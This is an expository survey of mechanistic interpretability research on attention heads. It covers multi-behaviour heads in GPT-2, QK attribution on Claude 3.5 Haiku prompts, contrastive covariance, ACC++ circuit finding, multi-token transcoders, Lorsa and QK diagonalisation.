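Top examples are a poor way to find such a boundary because they show only texts on which a head responds. The years from 1987 to 1999 would be missing from the list, and a reader would have to notice their absence. Once a reader has a guess about the rule, testing it on every case is easy and much more informative.

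Heads may normally have several behaviours. Kissane and colleagues studied all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small by training sparse autoencoders on the combined output of each layer's heads. For each head, they picked the ten features whose directions lay most heavily in that head's part of the output. They found that all ten were closely related in only 14 heads, and so estimate that about 90 per cent of the heads perform at least two tasks.

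The estimate depends on what counts as related. One person inspected the features for all the heads, and Kissane and colleagues accept that they may have missed some single-purpose heads because the common pattern was too abstract to see in ten features. For example, someone looking at a copying head might see ten different words and miss the single rule that connects them.

For one head, they checked the result without using autoencoders. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in completing "Image 2/8 … Image 5/" with 8, and predicts the random-looking characters in web addresses. They built a set of prompts for each task and removed the output of each head in layer 10 in turn. On both tasks, removing 10.2 affected the model's predictions more than removing any other head in the layer. This is good evidence that 10.2 has two unrelated uses, because the test measures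 an effect on predictions rather than a resemblance between examples. The test would be worth repeating on a random selection of the other heads.

### A head that selects answers

Luger and colleagues also examined a head that, in earlier work on multiple-choice questions, attended to the correct answer and copied that answer's label. None of the head's top examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions, which is unsurprising because such questions are rare in the data. Still, the result shows that naming a head after its behaviour on one task can be misleading.

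Outside the original task, this head's behaviours seemed to be variations on the same one, whereas the line-width head's had been unrelated. The head attended in a similar way when the model was about to name the sentiment of a text, and in a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it matched content that the model had marked as relevant with a sign that the model was about to produce such content, then copied what it had attended to into its output.

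The two views that had worked for the line-width head helped little here. The attention patterns gave only a vague impression, which Luger and colleagues say is typical of heads in middle layers. The query, key and output plots each showed one continuous cloud, but several behaviours could overlap in the few dimensions plotted.

So they examined the weights, passing the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key matrix and looking for other features that landed close to it. The closest ones also stood for various kinds of relevant content, although these features were almost perpendicular to one another in the residual stream. The key matrix evidently maps different kinds of relevant content to similar keys. For comparison, they did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, and its closest neighbours were all about years.

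The comparison makes a single broad behaviour more plausible, but Luger and colleagues call it only their best guess. They looked at a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test. "Attends to relevant content" would fit much of what attention heads do in general, and it's hard to think of an example that would contradict it. A useful description would have to specify which of several relevant items the head attends to, or some relevant content that it ignores.

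### A head that avoids members of the same set

The last of the four heads attends mostly between places, along with some people and sports teams. It sometimes attends from a team to a player more closely associated with another team, although its examples at first suggested that it links things that belong together, such as a team and its player. In one text, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. Luger and colleagues found the same pattern in sentences they wrote themselves. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

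They then generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and claim that all are in one country, when one is foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The rate expected by chance is about 20 per cent.

To see how this works, Luger and colleagues computed the head's query for each country and subtracted the average over all countries, then did the same with the keys for cities. The cosine similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities averaged −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, before the head applies its matrices, a country and its own cities had an average similarity of +0.17, so the head reverses the sign of an association that the model already has.

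The head lowers the scores of the country's own cities rather than raising the foreign city's score, and the softmax redistributes their weight to the remaining tokens. If the four own cities each score −2 and the foreign one scores 0, the foreign city receives a weight of 0.65 and each of the others 0.09, ignoring the rest of the sentence. An input synthesised to maximise the score of one pair would not reveal this rule, because the rule determines which pairs get low scores.

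The sign of each cosine is more meaningful than its size, because an equivalent model with different axes inside the head might give an average quite different from −0.47.

The results on real text were much less clear. Some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places, some showed attention among places in the same region with no odd one out, and many were hard to judge. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated part of what the head does with places. The 98 per cent therefore applies to one kind of sentence and doesn't measure how much of the head's ordinary behaviour the rule explains.

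One example did fit. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" to an "a" that carried Zambian features. To find where those features came from, Luger and colleagues ranked all heads by their attention from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of the Zambian charity and the only earlier token connected with the country. Someone reading only the tokens could not have guessed why "Ivory" attended to "a", which is one reason token patterns become harder to read in middle layers.

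Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, lowered the weight to 0.10. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. That is well above 0.08, as the rule predicts, but about three-quarters of the fall from Ivory Coast to Zambia also occurs with a typical country other than Zambia. Belonging to the same set seems to lower the attention, but something else about Ivory Coast must have made it so high to begin with.

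### Testing a description on new text

A description of a head is more convincing if it predicts the head's behaviour on text that was not used to write it. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) tests descriptions of features of head outputs in GPT-2 Small this way. For each feature, it takes the 100 pieces of text with the highest activations and 100 on which the feature is inactive, then splits them in half. It finds a rule on one half and uses that rule to predict whether the feature is active on the other. Precision is the share of predicted activations that occur, and recall is the share of actual activations that the rule predicts.

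The same procedure would suit a whole head if there were a clear rule to test. For the year behaviour, the rule "attends from the last three digits to the 1" would have high recall if all the positive cases came from the top of the ranking. The rule's failure would lower its precision only if the inactive cases included some years after 1986. Inactive cases drawn from random text would hardly ever contain one of those years split in the right place, so the inactive cases should resemble the active ones as closely as possible. Weak activations need testing too, because a rule can separate the strongest cases from the inactive ones and still be wrong about everything in between.

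Some heads may be hard to describe individually because several heads produce the behaviour together. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) trained transformers on artificial sequences whose correct computation was known in advance. Some heads specialised in one part of the computation, some shared a part with other heads, and some contributed to several parts. A single head's attention pattern could look meaningless even though the heads together carried out the computation precisely.

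There is also evidence of such sharing in a trained language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weights of attention layers into components that can each span several heads, and finds that they usually do. Even attending to the previous token, one of the simplest behaviours to read from an attention pattern, was spread over more than one head. In such cases, a single head's top examples would show only its part of the behaviour, mixed with parts of other behaviours.

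## Explaining an attention score by pairs of features

An attention score depends on the residual vectors at two tokens, so explaining it takes a pair of features, one at each token. Researchers can illustrate each feature with its top dataset examples and measure how much the pair adds to the score. Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown QK attribution, and HeadVis uses it to explain individual scores.

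### Multiplying out the score

QK attribution starts from sparse autoencoders for the residual stream. At the current token i and another token j, they give

x_i = Σ_a f_a d_a + c + ε_i

x_j = Σ_b g_b d_b + c + ε_j

Here f_a and g_b are the features' activations at the two tokens, d_a and d_b are the feature directions, and c is the autoencoder's constant, or bias. The error ε is the part of the vector that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The score is x_iᵀ M x_j, with M = W_QᵀW_K, so we can substitute both sums and multiply out:

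s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b f_a g_b (d_aᵀ M d_b) + terms with a bias or an error

The expression in brackets depends only on the model's weights and the dictionary, so each pair of features has a fixed coefficient in each head if we ignore rotary encoding. Only the activations change from text to text. Changing the axes inside the head does not change M, so these terms stay the same. If the layer normalises the residual stream first, Kamath and colleagues replace the normalisation with a linear approximation and apply it to the feature directions.

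One of their prompts is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The table uses invented numbers to show how one head's score from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" might break down.

| At the second "Aunt" | Name of an aunt or uncle | Any first name | Bias | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt or uncle | 3.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
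| Bias | 0.1 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Error | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The columns are the parts of the vector at "Sally", and the twelve entries add up to a score of 5.0. The largest entry, 3.0, could come from activations of 2 and 3 and a coefficient of 0.5. The entry of 1.2 comes from the bias at the current token, so the head would favour first names whatever that token was. Kamath and colleagues found a term of this kind in heads that complete aunts' names. The entries that involve an error add up to 1.1, so features don't explain more than a fifth of this score.

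Without the feature for aunts' and uncles' names, the table would lose its first column and the score would fall from 5.0 to 1.5. If the only other token had a score of 2, the attention weight on "Sally" would fall from 0.95 to 0.38.

Real tables are much larger. With 300 active features at each token, one score in one head has 90,000 feature pairs. Researchers sort the pairs by the size of their contributions and read the top of the list. This works well if a few pairs dominate, but badly if the score is the sum of thousands of small contributions.

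### Which heads carry an influence

Before explaining a score, researchers have to know which heads' scores matter for the output. Kamath and colleagues extended earlier work on attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another on a single prompt. For the Aunt Sally prompt, the older graph showed a strong link from features on "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", meaning that the model said "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". The graph treated all attention weights as fixed, so it could not show why the model attended to that token. It also added the heads together, so it did not show which heads contributed to the link.

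Head loadings fill the second gap. Suppose a source feature with direction v_s is active at one token with strength a_s, and a target feature with direction v_t is active in the next layer at another token with strength a_t. The loading of head h is

L_h = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) A_h

where W_O and W_V belong to head h, and A_h is the attention weight from the target's token to the source's token. A head has a large loading only if it attends to the source and also turns the source feature into something like the target feature. Let the activations be 2 and 3. A head with an OV coefficient of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.9 has a loading of 2.7. With the same coefficient and a weight of 0.1, the loading is 0.3. A head that attends just as strongly as the first but has a coefficient of 0.05 reaches only 0.27.

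The formula assumes that the influence passes through one attention layer. When features are several layers apart, it can pass through many combinations of heads. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, there are about 370,000 routes through five layers, not counting stops at other tokens. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and linking only features in adjacent layers. Two alternatives, which put dictionaries on the attention layers, accumulated more error from layer to layer. However, a link between adjacent layers can now also pass through a feed-forward layer, which isn't linear, so the link's strength may hold only for the prompt at hand.

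### Changing a feature inside the QK circuit

A pair can add a lot to a score that has no effect on the model's answer. To test for an effect, Kamath and colleagues scale a feature only where selected heads compute their queries or keys. For a key, this amounts to

k_j′ = W_K (x_j + (α − 1) g_b d_b)

where α = 1 changes nothing and α = 0 removes the feature. The selected heads' values still come from the original vector. If the model's answer changes, the cause must be that these heads attend differently, since what they would copy from each token is the same as before. Researchers can also raise or lower attention to chosen token positions directly, but scaling a feature tests a proposed reason for attending.

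On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" forward seemed to combine two rules, one for attending to any name and one for attending to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings between the two tokens, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, and reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" in those heads' keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The prompt evidently still led it to predict an aunt's name, but it could no longer retrieve the right one from the text.

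Kamath and colleagues suspect that so many heads are necessary because heads compensate for one another. When one head stops attending to a token, a head in a later layer may start attending to it, which researchers call the hydra effect. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not steering, they could produce the same change by steering fewer than half as many heads. This supports their explanation, though they leave a detailed study for later. If heads do compensate for one another, researchers who steer a single head and see no change in the output cannot conclude that the head played no part.

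In the usual account of induction, a head that attends to the previous token moves the information that "Sally" follows "Aunt" to the "Sally" position. Here, that head's scores came mostly from "first name" features at "Sally" matching features at the earlier token for a title before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." Matching first names to titles gives much the same result as attending to the previous token in this sentence, but would give different results elsewhere.

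A French prompt asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), and the model answers "grand" (big). Turning down query-side features for "opposite" made the model much less likely to say "grand", and it began to predict "petit" itself and synonyms such as "faible". Turning down "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect. The query features thus seem to contain the request for an opposite. An attention pattern alone could not have shown this, because it only links two words.

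#### Multiple choice

Kamath and colleagues also asked the model in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The heads that carried "B" to the end of the prompt matched "correct answer" features on that option's tokens. Part of the match came from the query's bias, so these heads always favour correct answers, but they do so more strongly when other query features indicate that the model has to answer a multiple-choice question.

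The tests weakened the "correct answer" features on option B, and two further versions also added them to option A or option C. Kamath and colleagues report that the resulting changes in the model's answer support the mechanism. In a follow-up on 129 two-choice questions, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (*Circuits Updates*, 2025) found that adding a statement of harmful intent cut accuracy from 100 to 48.1 per cent, about chance level. Negatively steering one refusal feature on the query side of some middle-layer heads raised it back to 93 per cent.

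This cannot be how models answer every multiple-choice question. The forum post *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* points out that an option's last tokens cannot always carry a mark of correctness. For example, if the options came before the question, their tokens could not contain information about which was right, because tokens in a language model receive no information from later tokens. The post also presents evidence that models use similar heads whether or not such a mark is possible. The steering tests can therefore be right about the prompts they cover but describe only one of several ways to reach the answer.

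#### Heads that check whether two things agree

One case used the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" The model outputs "Yes", or "No" if the prompt says "red" instead. Kamath and colleagues found two sets of heads that attend from the colour to "banana". In the concordance heads, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score, and the pair "red" and "banana" lowers it. In the discordance heads, the signs are reversed. Surprisingly, they found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the prompt.

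Both sets of heads read similar features from "banana". The concordance heads turn them into a feature for plausible properties, which leads to "Yes", and the discordance heads turn them into one for discordant statements, which leads to "No". The features that enter the two sets of heads therefore hardly differ between the prompts, and the older attribution graphs could not explain the two answers.

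To test this, Kamath and colleagues started from the "yellow" prompt, added a "red" feature to the heads' queries and reduced a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No", even at moderate steering strengths. Scaling the output of a single head of either kind also reversed the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each respond to a different aspect of a statement, while a single discordance head can signal that something is wrong.

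The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". At "23", the relevant features stood for numbers separated by an interval of 5, and they matched "5" but not "6" in the second number. Again, there was no clear sign that the model worked out the sum first. Evidence that doesn't depend on the autoencoders comes from the eigenvalues of M, which are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. It is not yet known how many kinds of agreement these heads can check.

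Sometimes tracing an attention score leads to an error term, which has a size but no top examples to interpret. For the question about the war, Kamath and colleagues could not work out how the model produces the "correct answer" features. These seem to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but error terms hid what other tokens contributed. Goel and colleagues also found that errors interacted with their refusal feature in ways they could not characterise.

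### Comparing matches with mismatches

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid the autoencoder altogether. The researcher chooses a property that might matter to a head, such as whether a word belongs to the category that the prompt asks about, and collects many queries with keys that match on this property and keys that do not. Everything else should be the same on average. The method then compares two averages:

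C⁺ = average of q kᵀ over matching pairs

C⁻ = average of q kᵀ over mismatched pairs

ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻

Each q kᵀ is a table of every query coordinate multiplied by every key coordinate. Suppose a head has two dimensions, its queries are (z, 1), and z is 1 for animals and −1 for fruit. A matching key is (z, 3) and a mismatched one is (−z, 3). If half the queries ask for animals, the averages are

C⁺ = [1, 0; 0, 3]

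C⁻ = [−1, 0; 0, 3]

ΔC = [2, 0; 0, 0]

with a semicolon between the rows. The 3 that all the keys share cancels, leaving only the coordinate that encodes the category. In a real head, a singular value decomposition of ΔC finds the corresponding directions. Lee and colleagues count as many of them as are needed to capture 99 per cent of the squared size of ΔC.

They first tried the method on single heads they had trained to find an item by two hidden properties. It recovered the number of dimensions of each property as long as the two together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. Otherwise, the properties shared dimensions and the method no longer separated them. To test the directions it found, they swapped the parts of two tokens' keys that lay along those directions. Swapping both properties moved all the attention from one token to the other, while swapping along random directions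 moved much less.

Lee and colleagues studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that pick out items of a requested category from a list. For fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, ΔC had rank one, with one direction on the query side and one on the key side. Swapping the five-dimensional part of the keys that covers all these categories shifted much of the attention, for example from a fruit to an animal, but not all of it, so the heads must also use something else.

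A second task described nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held one of them, such as the jam. A head can find the box by order (the jam came second, so attend to the second box) or by the identity of the object. Matching by order had a rank of two or three, and matching by identity nine or ten. Lee and colleagues report that the rank did not seem to depend on the number of objects, so the second figure does not appear to be an artefact of using nine. Swapping either the order or the identity part of the keys moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. The order test used objects that had not served as the query when the researchers computed ΔC, so the directions were not specific to one word.

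A visualisation might therefore show a category match with one pair of pictures or lists of examples, but it would need a whole set of pairs to show an identity match. The exact rank of ΔC does not depend on the head's internal axes, but the 99 per cent cut-off and the swaps do, because both use lengths and angles inside the head. Rotary encoding limits how much these lengths and angles can be changed in Llama's heads.

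The method can also divide a score into shares. Lee and colleagues split the query into an order part, an identity part and a remainder, and each part's share is its dot product with the key. In one example, the order part favoured a wrong box, a mistake that could easily be missed by looking only at the final attention weights. Some of the score in that example remained unexplained. If the order and identity directions overlap, the shares depend on which part is removed first.

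The main weakness of contrastive covariance is that a researcher has to think of the property beforehand. The method can only confirm a feature and measure how many dimensions it occupies, whereas an autoencoder can suggest one that nobody was looking for, such as rhyme. The property that the researcher names also may not be the unit that the head uses, since trained heads in the experiments sometimes split a property into independent components.

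### Finding the cause of an attention weight

A breakdown of one token's attention score doesn't cover the scores of the tokens competing with it. QK attribution can explain those scores in the same way, including any negative feature pairs that keep them low, but Kamath and colleagues still have to search for such effects by hand.

Another approach explains a head's attention to a token by finding what would have to be removed to prevent it. It grew out of *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024), which found that the features heads use to communicate in GPT-2 Small often lie along a few singular vectors. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) then looked for the smallest set of earlier components, writing in the smallest subspace, without which a head would not have attended to a given token.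 The paper calls what these components pass to the head attention-causal communication (ACC).

The original method replaces the attention weight with the token's score minus the other tokens' average score. It keeps the fewest singular pairs of M that account for this difference, then the fewest earlier components that supply the signals along them. Franco and Crovella found that these pairs spanned small subspaces, and that changing the signals there affected the model's performance while barely changing the residual stream. Some signals directed attention to sink tokens.

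Subtracting the rivals' average score poorly approximates the competition between tokens for attention when one rival scores much higher than the rest. Suppose the chosen token and one rival each score 5, and nine other tokens score −5. A signal that adds 2 to both of the leading scores gets a credit of 1.8, because it raises the average over the ten rivals by only 0.2. But removing the signal leaves the chosen token's attention weight at about 0.50. The method could therefore include components that barely affected where the head attended.

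*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACC++, which works with the attention weight itself.

1. Choose a head, a query token and the token it attends to.
2. Split the query token's residual vector into the outputs of all earlier components: the token embedding, the attention heads and the feed-forward layers.
3. Project each output onto each of the head's singular directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. For a head in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, this gives about 9,000 candidates.
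4. Estimate how much each candidate raises the attention weight, then remove candidates from the top of the list until the weight falls below a threshold.

The estimate in step 4 uses integrated gradients, a method that raises all the scores from zero to their actual values and adds up a candidate's effect along the way:

IG = ∫ p_s(t) [ C_s − Σ_j C_j p_j(t) ] dt, for t from 0 to 1

C_j is what the candidate adds to the score of token j, s is the chosen token, and p_j(t) is the attention weight of token j when the scores are at a fraction t of their actual values. The candidate gets credit only for adding more to the chosen token's score than it adds, on weighted average, to the scores of all the tokens. A candidate that adds equally to the scores of the chosen token and its strongest rival therefore gets little credit.

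On the key side, the procedure removes a component's output along a direction from all the tokens at once, because the attention each token receives depends on the other tokens' keys. The threshold is k divided by the number of tokens available, with k usually 2.5. For 20 tokens, it is 0.125, or 2.5 times an equal share. Repeating the search for each earlier head it finds produces a circuit for the whole prompt from a single run of the model.

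Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ mainly on sentences such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the model should answer "Kelly". In Gemma 2 2B, the average circuit had 688 components and 7,086 links with the original method, but 87 components and 215 links with ACC++. In GPT-2 Small, it shrank from 205 components and 639 links to 85 components and 154 links. The circuits matched those from earlier studies about as well as the original method's circuits did, and most signals used only one singular direction. Removing the signals affected the model's answers much more than removing random ones, although the residual vectors kept a cosine similarity of almost 0.99 to the originals.

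A small circuit is easier to read, but it may not be the only sufficient one. The search ranks the candidates once and removes them in that order, so it can miss a smaller set or an equally good alternative. It also does not trace signals back through feed-forward layers, so when such a layer writes a signal, the circuit does not show which earlier components caused it.

#### Top examples for a pair of directions

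The signals can serve as units for feature visualisation. A query-side signal p describes only the query side of a match, but M determines the key side. The unit-length key-side vector that scores highest with p is Mᵀp divided by its length. Franco and colleagues use this formula to find a partner for each signal, then search a text collection for the token pairs on which the two directions match most strongly. This gives a list of top dataset examples, each of which is a pair of tokens.

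A language model described each signal from its examples, and a language-model judge checked whether the description fitted those examples better than random ones. By this test, 63 per cent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. More than 13,000 signals were tested in each model, but all came from the two-name task. A vague description can also pass, since it only has to fit the signal's examples better than random ones. The largest model had the lowest percentage, so the method may not work as well in bigger models.

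The descriptions show how head 9.9 of GPT-2 Small finds the answer in the sentence about Jack and Kelly. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair, and head 9.9 matches that mark from the final "to". Matching the mark would select the wrong person when the repeated name comes second in the pair, as in "Justin and Daniel … Daniel gave". Head 9.9 then relies on vaguer signals about repeated structure, and its combined input from the query token points in a partly opposite direction.

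GPT-2's circuits for this task fell into two groups according to the order of the names, while Pythia's depended more on the surface wording. In a model trained on many languages, the circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, but the comparison covered only four languages, or six pairs. An explanation of a head based on one prompt may therefore fail on another prompt for the same task, even if the head attends to the right word in both.

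### When the distance matters

With rotary encoding, the coefficient of a feature pair becomes d_aᵀ W_Qᵀ R(τ) W_K d_b, where R(τ) is the rotation for a distance of τ tokens. The same two features can therefore raise the attention score at some distances and lower it at others. Suppose both features use the same coordinate pair, which rotates by one radian per token, and the feature pair adds 3.0 to the score at distance zero. It then adds 1.6 at one token, but subtracts 1.2 at two tokens and 3.0 at three. If the coordinates rotate by only 0.01 radians per token, the feature pair still adds 2.6 at 50 tokens.

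ACC++ handles this by rotating each token's vector according to its position before applying M, so one matrix and one set of singular vectors work for all distances. The scores are correct if W_Q and W_K have full rank, and Franco and colleagues found no problems in the models they checked. But this moves the effect of position into the token vectors rather than removing it, so the same output from an earlier component can produce different signals at two places in a text.

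Kamath and colleagues leave position out of their analysis of the Aunt Sally prompt, though they expect that it matters there. If a text mentions Aunt Sally, Uncle Bob and Mr. Jones, the rule that matches first names with titles does not explain why "Sally" attends to "Aunt" rather than to another title earlier in the text. Some other mechanism must favour the nearest title, and the feature pairs do not show it.

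## Splitting attention layers into smaller units

QK attribution explains one score in one head at a time, so it is less useful if the head is the wrong unit to study. A head can have several unrelated behaviours, and several heads may share one behaviour. Researchers address the same problem in feed-forward layers by replacing the neurons with a much larger set of trained features, only a few of which are active on any token. Luger and colleagues want an equivalent for attention layers, and expect its units to resemble attention heads, perhaps with a different number of dimensions. The methods tried so far differ mainly in how much of a head's work they learn.

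### Features of what the heads write

The simplest approach is to leave the heads as they are and train a sparse autoencoder on their outputs, as Kissane and colleagues did for GPT-2 Small in 2024. For each token, they concatenated the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one vector and trained the autoencoder to reconstruct that vector from a few features. Each feature has one activation per token, so a researcher can list its top dataset examples or steer with it, as with a feature of the residual stream.

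A researcher can also trace these features back to their sources. The layer's output at token i is the sum of what each head h moves there from each token j, and a feature's activation splits up in the same way. Leaving out the bias and the ReLU, it is

f(i) = Σ_h Σ_j e · o_ij^h

where e is the direction the feature reads and o_ij^h is what head h moves from token j to token i. If a feature has an activation of 4.0, the breakdown might show that one head contributed 2.5 from an earlier name and another contributed 1.5 from the same name.

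That breakdown holds only for the text being analysed. In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues pointed out that such a feature has no fixed set of heads, because different heads can contribute to it on different prompts. The feature's top examples show only the tokens where information arrives. The autoencoder also can't explain why the heads attended where they did, because its input is the heads' output.

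Jermyn and colleagues still found some use for these features in attribution graphs. Adding them showed the layer and token at which attention moved the information. The improvement was smaller than the researchers had expected, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

### Multi-token transcoders

A multi-token transcoder also represents the tokens that information comes from. It takes the residual stream entering a layer at every token of a text and learns to predict either the output of the attention layer or the residual stream after the whole layer. For each feature k, it works in three steps.

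1. An encoder reads each source token j separately and gives the feature an activation there, f_k(j), much as in an SAE.
2. The feature gets its own attention pattern, P_k(i, j) = Σ_h λ_kh A_ij^h, which is a weighted sum of the patterns of the layer's original heads. The weights λ_kh, called head loadings, are learned and stay the same for every text. An extra pattern in which each token attends only to itself allows a feature to stay where it is.
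3. The feature's strength at token i is z_k(i) = Σ_j P_k(i, j) f_k(j), and a decoder writes that amount along the feature's output direction.

Suppose a feature has a loading of 1 on head A and −1 on head B. At token 9, head A divides its attention equally between tokens 5 and 8, and head B does the same between token 8 and the first token. The feature's pattern is then 0.5 on token 5, 0 on token 8 and −0.5 on the first token. If the feature has an activation of 4 at tokens 5 and 8 and none at the first token, its strength at token 9 is 2, all of it from token 5. Someone looking at either head's pattern alone could not tell that token 5 matters more than token 8.

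A page for such a feature can show where it is active at the source, where it arrives, and which heads carry it. One could steer it by changing f_k before the information moves or z_k afterwards, though Jermyn and colleagues report no steering experiments.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer, one layer at a time, and many features had readable attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s, or the first break in a repeating code pattern. Another followed negative sentiment that was about to be negated, and its value changed sign where the sentiment turned. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction, and several often had almost identical head loadings. Some features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. The researchers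 compare this pattern to an edge detector but cannot yet explain it.

They also tested whether it helps to learn what information moves and how it moves at the same time. In one comparison, they trained the features as an ordinary SAE and then fitted a decoder that moved each feature through a single head. These features were much harder to interpret than those of single-head transcoders trained normally, and often attended broadly or to unrelated things. The features also predicted the layer's output no better, and sometimes much worse, except when very few were active. Where a head attends therefore seems to be linked to what it moves, which is a reason to prefer transcoders to SAEs on the output.

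However, the transcoder takes its attention patterns from the original heads, so it can show that a feature travels through heads A and B but not why those heads attended to a particular token.

### Low-rank sparse attention

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, learns its own attention patterns. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained it to predict the output of every attention layer in Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. A Lorsa head has queries and keys as large as an ordinary head's, but it reads one number from each token and writes along one direction:

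z_h(i) = Σ_j A_ij^h (w_h · x_j)

ŷ_i = Σ_h z_h(i) d_h, over the K heads with the largest z

Here w_h is the direction the head reads and d_h is the direction it writes. In Llama, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 heads of a layer, and 128 Lorsa heads are active at each token. Groups of 128 heads share one set of query and key weights to limit the number of parameters, so each layer has 256 different attention patterns. The replacement still has eight times as many parameters as the original layer.

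Because z is a single number per token, researchers can use it to rank examples by how strongly they activate a Lorsa head. Ordinary heads have no such activation. The terms summed to give z show which earlier tokens produced it. If a head reads values of 5 and 1 from two tokens and gives them attention weights of 0.7 and 0.2, they contribute 3.5 and 0.2 to z. He et al. call these contributions the z pattern. It can be more informative than the attention pattern, because a token that receives a lot of attention contributes nothing if it contains nothing the head reads.

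One head in Pythia performs induction only for the word "you". Its queries respond to the current token, typically "with", "thank" or "do", and its keys respond to a "you" that followed the same token earlier. It reads features for "you" and "your" at the attended token and makes "you" more likely to come next. He et al. also found heads for induction on last names, abbreviations and Italian text, heads that predict the next number in a sequence, and heads that attend only to the marker at the start of the text. In Llama, some heads attended from every later token of a sentence to words on one topic, such as the presidency.

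The arithmetic heads in Llama show how several simple units can specify one number. For "36+62=", three heads bring the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to. Three more heads identify 62 in the same way, using its last digit and two overlapping ranges.

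To compare Lorsa with SAEs on the attention output, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe units from their top examples and then predict their activity on other text. They tested activations and source tokens separately in each of Pythia's 12 layers, making 24 comparisons. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6, significantly lower in 3, and about the same in the other 15, where no difference was significant. Lorsa's heads seem about as readable as SAE features. Scores for both fell in the deeper layers.

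Lorsa leaves more of the layer's output unexplained than an SAE does. Some of this gap is expected because an SAE reconstructs a vector it receives as input, while Lorsa must predict that vector from the residual stream. But the two methods' errors also tend to occur on the same tokens and point in similar directions. He et al. suspect that both methods miss the same kind of structure. Most of the Lorsa heads they trained were inactive, a problem shared by SAEs on the attention output.

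Sharing queries and keys also makes individual heads harder to interpret. All the heads in a group must attend to the same tokens in the same proportions, but in some groups the heads had no clear connection in meaning. Explaining why one head attends to a token then means explaining a pattern that must also work for 127 other heads.

### Trying to explain the attention pattern

Jermyn and colleagues made a more direct attempt in a method called QK diagonalisation. One encoder turns a head's query into a list of feature activations, f_1(i), f_2(i) and so on, and another turns its key into a list of the same length, g_1(j), g_2(j) and so on. The method predicts the score as

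ŝ_ij = Σ_k f_k(i) g_k(j)

and passes the scores through a softmax. Training penalises the difference between the resulting attention weights and the head's actual ones, and rewards having few active features.

In QK diagonalisation, a query feature can match only the key feature with the same number, hence the name, whereas in QK attribution any feature at one token can match any feature at the other. With 300 active features on each side, diagonalisation gives at most 300 pairs, and each pair is a rule that a person could read.

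A head's singular pairs already reproduce every score with at most 64 or 128 products, so a learned decomposition is useful only if it needs far fewer active features. Jermyn and colleagues struggled to find a setup with one number on each side of a feature (rank one) that used so few features and also brought the normalised error down to about 0.25.

In nearly every version, roughly a thousand induction features produced almost all of the net effect on the scores, however many features the researchers allowed. When they trained on single heads, most of the time the other features were never active. Training on all the heads of a layer together made the other features active, but they cancelled out, with half raising the scores and half lowering them. The induction features were often readable and more subtle than literal copying. Some matched surnames, and others matched syllables in words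 beginning with C or K.

Poor training could explain the failure, but Jermyn and colleagues suspect that no reasonable number of rank-one features can reproduce attention patterns. They moved on to features with a short vector on each side, where the dot product of the two vectors gives the feature's contribution to the score.

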